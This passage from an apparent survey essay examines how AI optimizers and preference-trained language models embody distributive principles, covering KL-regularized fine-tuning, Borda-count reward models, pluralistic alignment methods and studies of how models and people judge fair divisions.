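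In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) calls the evidence for the AI Economist "suggestive rather than decisive". The ranking of tax systems depends on the welfare function, and people may respond to taxes in ways that the simulation doesn't allow, such as emigrating. Rawat also points out that Zheng and colleagues don't specify what kind of equilibrium the planner and workers should reach. Training may stop changing the taxes without having found the best ones.

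Later work has mostly made the simulations larger. Rawat describes a 2024 study by Mi and colleagues, who matched a simulated economy to US data and scaled it up to ten thousand households. The households again learned to avoid taxes. In a 2025 follow-up with a thousand households, the learned policy raised output per person to about four times its level under Saez's taxes and nineteen times its level under the 2022 US federal income tax. Gains that large probably reflect the simulated economy more than the taxes. Output per person is an average, so it doesn't show who received the gains.

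Biswas and colleagues (2025), whose work Rawat also summarizes, trained climate policies for 57 world regions on two goals, lower temperatures and higher economic output, using a hundred different weightings instead of committing to one formula. They kept every policy that no other policy beat on both goals, and also reported a measure of inequality between regions. A government would still have to choose one policy, but it could first compare the consequences of different weightings.

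## How can an optimizer end up protecting what people already have?

The vote-trained referees and the tax planners mostly redistributed people's holdings. A status quo rule would protect those holdings, even where that helps nobody produce more. Experiments show that some people apply such a rule when they divide money between strangers. Experiments also show that fine-tuned language models keep tendencies of the model they started from. A constraint, a bargaining formula or the designers' measure of welfare can also make an optimizer protect the status quo, and in those cases the protection follows mathematically.

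### When approval depends on what people expected

People often judge a payout against a *reference point*, such as what they had before, and mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size. This can stop an optimizer from redistributing. Suppose one person holds 5 coins, another holds 15, and a planner maximizes the sum of the logarithms of their holdings. The planner moves five coins, so that both have 10. If every loss from the starting point counts double, the planner stops when they hold 6.67 and 13.33. If losses count triple, it moves nothing.

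Charité, Fisman and colleagues (2022), in *Reference points and redistributive preferences*, tested whether people take other people's reference points into account. They told participants that a coin flip had given $5 to one stranger and $15 to another, and let them move money between the two. The choice did not affect the participants' own pay. One group read that the strangers already knew their amounts, while the other read that the strangers would learn only their final amounts.

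When the strangers didn't know, participants moved $4.35 on average, or 87 percent of the $5 needed for equality. When the strangers knew, participants moved $3.60, or 72 percent. (Among those who did this task first and didn't rush, the figures were 93 and 77 percent.) The share who moved nothing rose from 12 percent to about 25 percent when the strangers knew. Hardly anyone chose a division between the original split and equality. This makes sense if participants wanted to avoid disappointing people, because a partial transfer disappoints the richer stranger and still leaves the two unequal.

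For comparison, participants moved $1.81 less when the strangers had earned their amounts by answering test questions than when a coin flip had decided the amounts. Just knowing the amounts had a bit less than half the effect of merit.

Most of these choices were hypothetical, but the effect also appeared in a session where each choice had a 10 percent chance of becoming real. The effect was somewhat smaller, and only marginally significant, when participants read that the strangers had been warned the amounts might change, so some participants may have been reluctant to break what looked like a promise. It is also unclear whether the effect comes from participants' own loss aversion. In an earlier working paper, *Reference Points and Redistributive Preferences* (2015), Charité, Fisman and Kuziemko reported that it came from participants who themselves took risks to avoid losses. In the 2022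 version, the effect was no stronger among loss-averse participants, but the measures of loss aversion barely agreed with one another.

Nobody trained a system on these choices, and what a system learned from them would depend on how it combined them. Most participants in both groups made the amounts equal, so a system that copied the most common choice would give each stranger $10. A system that reproduced the average choice would give $8.60 and $11.40 to strangers who knew their starting amounts.

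A reference point can be something other than what people own. In the vote experiments it may have been the equal split shown on the players' screens, which would favour equality. Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025), in *From self-interest to collective action*, studied groups of four who chose how much to take from a shared resource. In the first five of ten rounds, the menu started at a preset number that players could change. People took more when the preset was 23 tokens, which would have left everyone with nothing if all four had accepted it, and less when it was 11. Both effects faded, the lower preset's sooner, so a system that learned from early rounds would be influenced more by the designer's choice of preset than one that learned from later rounds.

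### Rules under which nobody may lose

A designer can also protect holdings directly, by requiring that

xᵢ ≥ hᵢ for every person i,

where hᵢ is what the person has now and xᵢ what they will have. Imagine three people with 10, 30 and 80 coins, and a policy that raises the total from 120 to 150. A planner that maximizes the sum of square roots would give each of them 50. Under the constraint, the best it can do is 35, 35 and 80. If the total doesn't grow, the constraint forbids every transfer, and the planner's egalitarian objective has no effect.

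Requiring unanimous consent does much the same when people vote according to their own earnings. A two-thirds threshold already gave opponents extra weight in Krishna and Morgan's model, and unanimity goes further by letting anyone who would lose block the change. Everyone has the same veto, but it protects 80 coins for one person and 10 for another.

People's ability to leave can create a similar floor even if no designer asks for one. *Topping Up and Optimal Redistribution* (Kang and Watt, 2026) models a government that offers a good such as housing to people who can always buy it on a private market. The government can't give out cash through the programme, and it can't see how much of the good each person demands, so it has to offer everyone the same menu. Nobody accepts terms worse than the market's. If people may also top up, those with high demand can take the subsidized amount meant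 for others and buy the rest privately.

Kang and Watt prove that whether the government should intervene can depend on whether people can top up. If they can't, the government should intervene if anyone's welfare weight exceeds the value of public money in other uses. If they can, it should intervene only if the average weight of everyone above some level of demand exceeds that value. Suppose the weights are 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6 for the thirds of the population with low, middle and high demand, and public money is worth 1.2. If the government could prevent topping up, it would subsidize, because 1.5 is more than 1.2. If it can't, the highest such average is 1.0, for the whole population, so it should leave the market alone. An observer who saw only the untouched market might conclude that the government had no special concern for the low-demand group.

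### Splitting only what an agreement adds

Bargaining formulas start from what each side would get without a deal. The best known, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, maximizes the product of the two sides' gains:

(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are the fallbacks. If two people divide 100 coins and their fallbacks are 40 and 0, the product is (x₁ − 40)(100 − x₁). It is highest midway between 40 and 100, so the first person gets 70 and the second 30. The agreement adds 60 coins to what they would have had, and each gets half of that. With no fallbacks they would split the coins evenly. Every extra coin of fallback moves half a coin from the other person to its owner, however she came by it.

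The same thing can happen in an election. In Coughlin and Nitzan's model, vote-seeking candidates maximize the product of the voters' utilities. Candidates promise 50 and 50 if utility is the number of coins these two people receive, but 70 and 30 if it is each person's gain over their fallback. An engineer who subtracts a baseline from everyone's payout, perhaps just to make the numbers comparable, would switch from the first measure to the second. When votes depend on the difference between two payouts, as in Koster and colleagues' formula, the baseline cancels out and subtracting it changes nothing.

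### Fine-tuning that stays close to the old model

Developers of language models usually start with a trained model and adjust it to earn more reward, for instance from a model of people's preferences. To keep the text coherent and to stop the system from exploiting flaws in the reward, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

average reward − β × average of log(new probability / old probability).

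The second average is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The model that maximizes this objective gives each answer a

new probability proportional to old probability × exp(reward/β).

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the old model as a prior belief and the reward as new evidence. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the same formula applies whether the reward comes from human preferences or from checking that an answer is correct.

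Suppose a model that proposes how to divide a fund initially suggests payment by contribution 80 percent of the time and an equal split 20 percent. Fine-tuning then gives the equal split a reward that is higher by 1, which in the standard model of comparisons means that people prefer it 73 percent of the time. At β = 1, the two answers end up in the ratio 0.8 to 0.2 × 2.718, or 0.8 to 0.54, so the model still suggests payment by contribution about 60 percent of the time.

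The outcome depends on β, unless the two answers earn the same reward:

| β | Share of the common answer if the rarer one earns 1 more | Share of the common answer if both earn the same |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 80% |
| 1 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.72 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 80% |

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) proves that equally rewarded answers keep their old ratio at any β. It also shows that a better but rarer answer becomes as likely as the more common one when β equals the reward advantage divided by the logarithm of the old ratio (here 1/log 4, or 0.72). Developers often use a far smaller β, such as 0.001. At that setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as another that started out equally common. Light penalties therefore do little to preserve a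 habit that earns even slightly less reward. The old habit survives where people are indifferent, or where their disagreements cancel out in the reward.

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case, in which the tuned model almost entirely ignores a minority's preferences. If the starting model had favoured the other option 99 to 1, the tuned model would choose the equal split only 2.7 percent of the time at β = 1, even though 73 percent of comparisons favoured it. A perfect model of people's preferences wouldn't remove the bias, because it comes from the starting model.

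Xiao and colleagues looked for this in two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In sampled pairs of responses, the starting models usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward models' preferences were much less lopsided. Replacing the usual penalty with one that rewards variety among plausible answers reduced the gap between the tuned model's preferences and the reward model's by 29 percent for Llama and 41 percent for OPT. But the lopsided starting probabilities may come partly from differences in length, since every extra word makes an exact response less likely. The experiment demonstrates that tuned models inherit a bias towards particular responses, but it doesn't test whether they inherit a principle for dividing money.

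Removing the penalty can also silence a minority. Xiao and colleagues point out that a system that maximizes reward with no penalty will always give the answer that 51 percent of people prefer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the loss of variety to maximizing average reward, and lists KL penalties among the remedies researchers have tried. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two views: staying close to the starting model preserves variety if that model is already capable, but hinders learning if it is weak. By the same logic, the penalty should protect a minority's idea of fairness if it appears often in the starting model's answers, and hold it back if it appears rarely.

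The penalty protects a model's habits, so it would protect people's property only if the starting model already tended to leave holdings alone. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that language models facing moral dilemmas preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Those dilemmas were not about dividing money, though, and in the paper's separate set of social dilemmas, the models were more altruistic than people.

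### Weights taken from past decisions

A planner with an explicit welfare formula can still inherit the status quo if its designers estimate the weights from existing policy. Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, did this when they applied the AI Economist to the COVID-19 pandemic. In their simulation, the 50 US states and Washington, D.C., choose how strictly to restrict activity, and the federal government chooses how much money to pay out. Each state maximizes

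α × H + (1 − α) × E,

where H is a health score based on deaths, E is an economic score, and α is the state's weight on health. The scores are scaled so that the strictest policy gives H = 1 and E = 0, and the loosest gives the reverse.

To set α, Trott and colleagues ran each state's actual 2020 policy through the simulation and recorded its health score, H, and economic score, E. They assumed that the best attainable combinations lie on a curve, E = (1 − H)ˣ, that passes through this point. They then chose the α that made the point the best on the curve. For example, if a state's policy scored H = 0.5 and E = 0.7, x is 0.51 and α is 0.42. For a stricter state with H = 0.8 and E = 0.4, α would be 0.53.

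The calculation assumes that past policy was optimal. If a governor kept businesses open because of bad advice or pressure from donors, the calculation infers that health was a low priority, and the planner then applies that priority on behalf of everyone in the state. Economists use the same reasoning, known as inverse-optimum estimation, to study tax systems.

Although the optimizer used weights inferred from the actual policies, it did not reproduce those policies. The learned policies were stricter early on and relaxed sooner, with fewer deaths and higher average unemployment. Measured by the inferred weights, welfare was 4.7 percent higher at the federal level and improved in 33 of the 51 jurisdictions. These gains cast some doubt on the weights, because the method used to infer them assumed that the actual policies were already on the curve of best attainable outcomes.

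The amount the federal government paid out depended heavily on the choice of weights. With the inferred weights, it paid out $35 billion on average, compared with $630 billion in reality. When Trott and colleagues quadrupled the government's weight on health relative to the economy, it paid out $4.4 trillion. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the learned policy as one that would minimize deaths without an undue fall in employment, but how much of a fall is "undue" depends on α.

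Trott and colleagues inferred the weights so that they could compare learned policies with real ones on equal terms. They stress that anyone using such a system to make policy should state the priorities first, and they don't endorse using the learned policies.

### Approval measured in money

Some systems measure approval by what people would pay, which gives the rich more weight even when everyone benefits equally. Suppose utility is the logarithm of a person's coins, and a new park would raise the utility of anyone living nearby by 0.1. Someone with 100 coins would pay up to 9.5 coins for it, and someone with 1,000 coins would pay up to 95. A planner that adds up these offers would build a park for one rich person before building one for nine poor people, whose offers total 86 coins. In effect, it multiplies each person's utility by their wealth, whereas the AI Economist's first objective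 divided utility by wealth.

This measure also gives the planner no reason to redistribute money. Everyone would pay one coin for one coin, so every division of a fixed fund scores the same, and a transfer that costs anything to carry out scores worse than leaving holdings as they are. Designers can avoid the problem by setting welfare weights separately from demand, as Kang and Watt do. They give housing assistance as a case where people with lower demand may have the stronger claim.

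### The case for protecting expectations

One defence of status quo rules is consent, since nobody has to be forced into an agreement that leaves no one worse off. In the bargaining example, the person with a fallback of 40 would refuse an offer of 35, and the other would then get nothing. But this argument only supports giving her at least 40. She would also gain from an even split, so consent alone can't justify paying her 70, which is her fallback plus half of what the agreement adds. It also can't justify the starting point, which the person with no fallback may never have agreed to.

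Stability is another reason to stay near the baseline. When Xiao and colleagues first removed the usual penalty for departing from the starting model during fine-tuning, OPT-1.3B's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is, was about 2,300, compared with about 7 with the penalty. The effect on Llama-2-7B was much smaller, with a perplexity of 7.2 compared with 5.5. Their final method used the starting model to judge which answers were plausible, without copying its preferences among them. Trott and colleagues let each state change its restrictions at most once every 28 days, which slows departures from current policy without ruling any out.

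People also make plans around what they have. Charité and colleagues asked participants to set a tax rate for a manager whose salary had doubled to $250,000 when a larger firm took over his employer. Participants generally chose a lower rate if the raise had come five years earlier than if it was new. The difference was between 1.2 and 1.7 percentage points when the researchers pooled these answers with those about a lottery winner, for whom the effect was smaller and not significant. Participants may have been thinking of the manager's mortgage or his years of work, as well as what he was used to.

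Protecting expectations does little for people who have always had little, because they tend to expect little. Charité and colleagues cite the economist Gunnar Myrdal's 1940s study of American race relations, in which white Southerners justified Black people's poverty by saying that Black people were used to it. Expectations also change as people who lose income get used to having less, so a planner that gave full weight to disappointment could still redistribute a great deal over time. It would have a reason to start early, before the rich became more attached to what they had.

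## What rules emerge from learning on people's comparisons?

A fine-tuned language model's answers depend on what people prefer and how training combines their preferences, except where the starting model already determines the outcome. Developers usually pool comparisons from many raters, ignore who made each one, and fit a single *reward model*, which scores every answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters disagree, such a model ranks answers by Borda count.

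### How fitting scores becomes a voting rule

A standard reward model gives each option a score, s, and predicts that a person will prefer option a to option b with probability

σ(s(a) − s(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the observed comparisons most probable. At the best fit, every option a satisfies

sum over b of σ(s(a) − s(b)) = sum over b of p(a, b),

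where b runs over all the other options and p(a, b) is the share of comparisons in which people preferred a to b. The model thus predicts the right total number of wins for each option, even if it gets individual match-ups wrong.

If a won more often than b overall but its score were no higher, the model would predict that a does no better than b against any opponent, so a's predicted total could not exceed b's. But predicted totals equal actual totals, and a's actual total is higher, so a must have the higher score. An option's average win rate is its Borda count on a different scale, which proves the theorem.

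The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of options compared equally often, and a model that can give any score to any option. Adding a penalty on large scores doesn't change the ranking.

Here is what the theorem implies for a choice between distributive principles. Five raters compare three ways to divide a common fund. "Equality" pays everyone the same, "desert" pays by contribution, and "floor" guarantees everyone a minimum and pays out the rest by contribution. Two raters rank floor first, equality second and desert last. The other three rank desert first, floor second and equality last. A first place earns two Borda points and a second place earns one:

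| Rule | Points from the two raters | Points from the three raters | Borda count | Fitted score (equality = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1.55 |
| Desert | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1.24 |
| Equality | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Floor wins even though three of the five raters prefer desert to both alternatives. The fitted model overestimates how often people choose floor over desert (58 percent predicted, 40 percent actual) and underestimates how often they choose floor over equality (82 percent predicted, 100 percent actual). These errors cancel out, since floor's two win rates add up to 140 percent in both the predictions and the data.

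*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pattern of preferences, with colours as the options, to argue against standard training. It objects that standard training can overrule a majority and that an irrelevant option can change the winner. If the raters had compared only floor and desert, desert would have won by three to two. Adding equality, which nobody ranks first, makes floor the winner. One defence of this result is that nobody ranks floor last, while two of the five raters rank desert last.

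The result also depends on how often raters compare each pair of principles. If they compared floor with desert more than twice as often as either of the other pairs, desert would get the highest score. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that real training is far from the even mix that the theorem assumes. Each rater sees only a few of the practically unlimited answers, often to hand-picked prompts, and the raters may not represent the wider population. An engineer who chooses which answers raters compare can therefore change which principle wins.

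### What comparisons leave out

A comparison records which option someone prefers but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for US college applicants, trained on feedback from mostly well-off users. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention it less. Suppose that reading about the grant lowers utility by one unit for 80 percent of users and raises it by ten units for the other 20 percent. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 1.2, but users prefer the answer without it in 80 percent of comparisons.

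If people rated answers on a common scale of utility, an ordinary regression would recover each answer's average utility. Comparisons rank answers in the same order as these averages if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Many distributive choices fail this condition, because a transfer can help a few people greatly while leaving everyone else slightly worse off.

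Pooling also penalizes options that divide people. Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. All raters valued options below 0.8 at their number. For options from 0.8 upwards, half the raters got twice the number and half got nothing, so the average still equalled the number. The fitted model closely followed the Borda count, under which option 0.6 wins 70 percent of its comparisons and option 1.0 wins only 55 percent, despite its higher average utility.

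A Borda count doesn't always favour compromises. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) construct a case that treats three kinds of query as voters and three strategies for answering them as candidates. The strategy with the highest total utility isn't the best for any single query, and it comes second in the Borda count. The paper also proves that no method of learning from comparisons avoids this problem entirely. Even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, the best achievable utility can exceed what training delivers by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies.

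*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same measure, the ratio of the best possible average utility to the average that training achieves. Its bounds are much less pessimistic because it assumes that people choose with some randomness. Strength of feeling then affects the count, as it does with uncertain votes in an election. But average utility is itself a distributive principle, since maximizing it justifies any loss to one person that brings others a larger total gain.

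Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, a well-known weakness of the Borda count. In the example, the three supporters of desert could claim to prefer equality to floor. Desert would then win with 6 points, against 5 for equality and 4 for floor. If the two supporters of floor responded by claiming to like equality best, equality would win with 7 points, even though all five raters prefer floor to equality.

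How the trained system chooses between answers can change the rule again. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that chooses each answer with the probability its fitted model predicts. If people's utilities are weighted sums of the answers' features, and the questions in use match those in training, everyone's expected benefit is the same as if a randomly drawn rater had answered each question. In the example, such a system would choose floor 1.4 times on average over the three possible match-ups, desert 1.2 times and equality 0.4 times, as randomly drawn raters would. A system that always picks the higher-scoring option would choose floor twice, desert once and equality never.

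### Other ways to combine the same comparisons

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports that a single averaged objective systematically under-serves groups with minority preferences, in an experiment with controlled preference data. Researchers have proposed several replacements. Applied to the five raters, they produce different mixtures of the three rules:

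| Method | Floor | Equality | Desert | Principle built in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model, highest score | 100% | 0% | 0% | Highest average win rate |
| Maximal lottery | 0% | 0% | 100% | Majority preference |
| Worst-off group | 67% | 0% | 33% | Priority for the least satisfied group |
| Proportional to first choices | 40% | 0% | 60% | Influence according to numbers |

A *maximal lottery* assigns probabilities to the options so that no other assignment would beat it, on average, in a majority comparison. When one option beats every other head to head, as desert does here, it gets a probability of 100 percent. Removing equality from the list doesn't change this result for the five raters. If instead desert beat floor, floor beat equality and equality beat desert, all by the same margin, each option would get a probability of one third. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that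 Nash learning from human feedback, an existing family of training methods, approximates maximal lotteries. These methods search for a model whose answers no rival model could beat more than half the time.

A majority principle gives nothing to the two raters who like desert least. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that Nash learning, like standard training without a penalty, always chooses the option favored by the larger of two groups, even if that group is only slightly larger, so a tiny change in numbers can reverse the outcome. They propose that the probability of each option should reflect the share of people who rank it first. Drawing one rater at random and following that person's first choice would do this exactly, and gives the last row of the table.

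Pooled comparisons don't always reveal those shares. If half of a group ranks desert first, floor second and equality last, and the other half ranks them in reverse, every comparison is a tie. Every comparison would also be a tie if half ranked floor first, desert second and equality last, and the other half ranked them in reverse, but then desert would be nobody's first choice. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate the range of shares that could have produced the comparisons and guarantee each group at least some fraction of its proportional influence. Their principle depends only on first choices, so it makes no difference that the three supporters of desert would accept floor as their second choice.

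The worst-off-group method, MaxMin-RLHF, fits a separate reward model for each group and trains the language model to raise the lowest of the groups' rewards. *MPO* (2025) calls this strategy egalitarian but adds that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that fitting several reward models takes a lot of computation. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) notes that groups often share values and uses data from one group to help learn about another. The percentages in the table assume that each group gets two units of utility from its first choice, one from its second and none from its last. They would be the same if the two supporters of floor were part of a population of a million.

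"Worst off" here means least satisfied with the answers, not necessarily the poorest. If a wealthy minority disliked every answer that recommended taxing it, this method would favour that minority. The designer must also decide how to compare satisfaction across groups. Comparisons show only the differences between one person's scores, so adding five to all the scores of floor's supporters would fit the data equally well. The other group would then always count as worst off, and the method would choose desert every time. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that a weighted sum of groups' rewards, up to an added constant, is the only combination that gives the same best system for all the rewards consistent with the comparisons.

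Wojtowicz and colleagues set the zero point explicitly by measuring each person's benefit against a system that chooses at random. They then maximize total benefit while keeping everyone above a chosen minimum. This resembles a status quo rule with random choice as the baseline. Mathematically, a minimum that constrains the result raises the welfare weight of the people it protects. In data from 2,387 people who had compared language models' answers, maximizing total utility left some people worse off than random choice did, as did standard pooled training and the random-rater rule. Setting minimums prevented larger losses, but average benefit fell as the researchers raised them, mostly because satisfying a small number of people's preferences reduced the benefit to everyone else.

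### When stakeholders' models vote on food donations

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, deliberately chose the Borda rule and applied it to distributing donated food. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops and other donors to organizations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers had assigned donations by hand, often based on convenience, and 20 percent of the recipient organizations were getting 70 percent of the donations.

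Over a year, Lee and colleagues asked donors, recipient organizations, volunteers and staff to compare possible recipients of a donation, which differed in features such as distance from the donor, the local poverty rate and the time since the last donation. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's comparisons. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, and then chose whichever better represented their views, the model or the rule. For each new donation, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. A dispatcher then sees the top recommendations with an explanation.

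When the researchers tested the algorithm on past donations, the participants' models led it to distribute food more equitably than the dispatchers had, giving more to recipients with greater need without making trips longer. Prioritising need can conflict with keeping trips short because donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest recipient tends to favour those areas.

The emphasis on need came only partly from the votes. The nonprofit already wanted a more equitable distribution, and the researchers gave the models several measures of need, chosen after interviewing stakeholders. The group was small. It started with 23 participants, of whom 15 completed every session, and all but one were white. The people who eat the food didn't take part, and staff of the recipient organizations spoke for them.

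The choice of the Borda rule may have mattered less than the choice of participants and features. Wojtowicz and colleagues reanalysed the comparisons and found that participants differed more in the strength of their preferences than in the direction. Following one randomly drawn participant's preferences would have lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare. When people broadly agree on direction, different voting rules tend to give similar answers. In comparisons of language models' answers, they found more disagreement about direction, so the rule for combining those comparisons probably matters more.

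Because Lee and colleagues kept a model of each person, they could also show a dispatcher how each stakeholder group ranked a recommended recipient, and they could have replaced the Borda rule without collecting new comparisons. A developer with only a pooled reward model can't do either.

### What language models judge to be fair

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) compares how people and finished language models divide goods among others. When only one division gave everyone a share of equal value, by each person's own valuation, people often chose it, even if another was more efficient. In one problem it was people's most common answer, at 32.6 percent, while GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts and the other models never did. The models usually favoured efficiency, and continued to ignore the equal division when the researchers made the alternatives more unequal.

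In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) instead gave the model a personal stake. They took 1,500 judgments that 150 people had made about their own shares of a pirate treasure, and asked seven models the same questions in the same order. Each treasure had ten items to divide among four pirates, and the researchers drew each pirate's value for each item at random. In one example, the participant values the whole treasure at $236 and receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73. That is 31 percent of the total value, more than an equal share of 25 percent.

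The models agreed with the matching person in 55 to 67 percent of cases. No model could reach 100 percent because people disagree with one another, so Han and colleagues also compared each model's usual answer with people's usual answer. The two matched on 60 to 82 percent of the questions. Agreement was highest when the share was very small or very large, where people also mostly agreed with one another. Larger and newer models did no better. Phi-4, a small open model, came closest to people on both measures, and DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, was furthest away.

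The divisions were designed to meet particular standards of fairness. In an *envy-free* division, nobody would prefer someone else's share. In a *proportional* one, each of four people values their own share at a quarter of the total or more. Looser standards allow a small shortfall, such as one that a single extra item would make up. People and models ranked the standards similarly when they could see everyone's share. But most models judged envy-free divisions fair more often than people did, and divisions under the other standards less often. People accepted the looser standards about half the time, while the advanced reasoning models almost never did.

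How strict a model appeared depended heavily on the question. Some questions asked whether the participant's share was acceptable. Others asked whether the participant wanted to keep it or swap with another pirate, and the researchers counted keeping it as judging it fair:

| Participant | Judged fair when asked if the share was acceptable | Judged fair when offered a swap |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 31% |
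| Phi-4-14B | 63% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 58% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43% | 27% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 46% |

Every model was stricter than people about what was acceptable. When offered a swap, most models kept their shares about as often as people did, and DeepSeek-R1 kept its share more often. The claim that models have higher standards of fairness therefore applies mainly to questions about what is acceptable. Changing "acceptable" to "fair" also lowered the models' approval, though it affected the advanced reasoning models less.

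Han and colleagues looked for an explanation in the written reasoning of three models, using another language model to label the standard behind each answer. When the models were shown only their own share, the standard was usually whether it was at least a quarter of the total. When the question offered a swap, the standard was usually the model's own gain alone, unless the division was envy-free. The wording of a question can therefore introduce a distributive principle after training. A company that asks a model whether an offer is acceptable may get an answer based on a different standard from one that asks whether to trade, even if neither mentions fairness.

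When a swap would leave both pirates at least as well off, every model made one in more than 80 percent of cases, while people did so in fewer than half. Some people also made swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most models never did. So the models look more efficient than people but less generous, at least when their instructions give them a share of their own.

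A stricter standard can also leave people worse off. With indivisible items, a perfectly fair division often doesn't exist. If a model negotiating for someone insists on a perfectly fair division, it might reject an offer that the person would gladly have taken.

Fine-tuning did little to bring the models closer to people. Han and colleagues trained Phi-4 and Gemma-3 on the human answers. Phi-4 agreed with people more often on whether a share was acceptable, but only because it gave the most common human answer without distinguishing fair shares from unfair ones. Gemma-3's accuracy on the swap questions fell by more than 40 percent. The researchers blame the small dataset and don't rule out that fine-tuning could work. A model that copies the most common answer can score well on agreement while leaving out the minority's view, and most of the disagreement among people is in the hard cases.

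The participants were mostly from the United States and Canada, and people elsewhere may hold different views. Also, no one in the problems had a special claim based on need, merit or past disadvantage. A preference for envy-free divisions of a found treasure is therefore weak evidence of how a model would divide wages or donated food.

### Where a finished model's principles come from

Tests of finished models can't establish that preference training produced these patterns. A model first learns from a huge amount of text, then usually from examples of good answers, and then from comparisons. Developers also train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check. That training might encourage a model to treat fairness questions as calculations, which would fit the strictness of the reasoning models. Han and colleagues' experiment doesn't isolate the effect of this training,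 however.

In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) argues that researchers need to compare models at each stage of training. If a *base model*, one trained only on text, already favours the worst off, the text is a likely source. If the tendency first appears after training on example answers, those examples may have introduced it. If preference training makes a model's answers more uniform and fills them with the language of universal rights, the raters or the developer's instructions may have selected a consensus. Neuman adds that a base model isn't neutral either, because its training text contains much more writing by some people than by others.

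Changing only the comparisons would be a more direct test. Siththaranjan and colleagues did this on a question unrelated to distribution. They trained reward models in the same way on comparisons of helpfulness, comparisons of harmlessness, and both together. Each model then scored pairs of responses to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness gave the harmful response the higher score in 52 percent of pairs, the one trained on harmlessness in 4 percent, and the one trained on both in 25 percent. An equivalent experiment on distribution could train copies of one base model on comparisons from raters who favour desert, raters who favour equality, and a mixture of the two. If the copies then divided money differently, the comparisons would have to be the cause.

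## Would other people approve another rule, and does approval make a rule fair?

Raters who think people should get what they deserve would probably train a different system from raters who favour equality, so it matters how many people hold each view. It also matters how clearly their votes express that view, because a vote can reflect the voter's own interests as well as an idea of fairness. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied people's ideas of fairness by asking them to divide money or goods, often between strangers.

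### Needs, floors and responsibility

In *On Dividing Justly* (1984), Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel asked applicants to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between two people. In one version, both people wanted the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones got 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and nothing from avocados, while Smith got 50 milligrams from either fruit. Eighty-two percent of respondents gave Jones eight grapefruit and Smith everything else, so that each got 800 milligrams. In another version, Jones and Smith wanted the fruit for its taste, and the amounts they would pay for each fruit were in the same proportions. Only 28 percent chose the same division in this version. The most popular answer, with 35 percent, gave Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, which produces the highest total value.

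If the numbers are utilities, a social welfare function that depends only on them gives the same division in both versions. Most respondents thought that needing vitamins and liking grapefruit justify different divisions, so no such function can reproduce their judgments.

The philosopher John Rawls argued that people choosing the rules of their society behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing what position they would occupy, would arrange its inequalities to benefit the worst off. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested this prediction in experiments described in *Choosing Justice* (1992). Groups of five students discussed several principles for distributing income and tried to agree on one. A random draw then decided each student's income. Almost no group chose to maximize the lowest income. About three quarters chose to maximize the average income subject to a guaranteed floor,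 whose level they had to set themselves.

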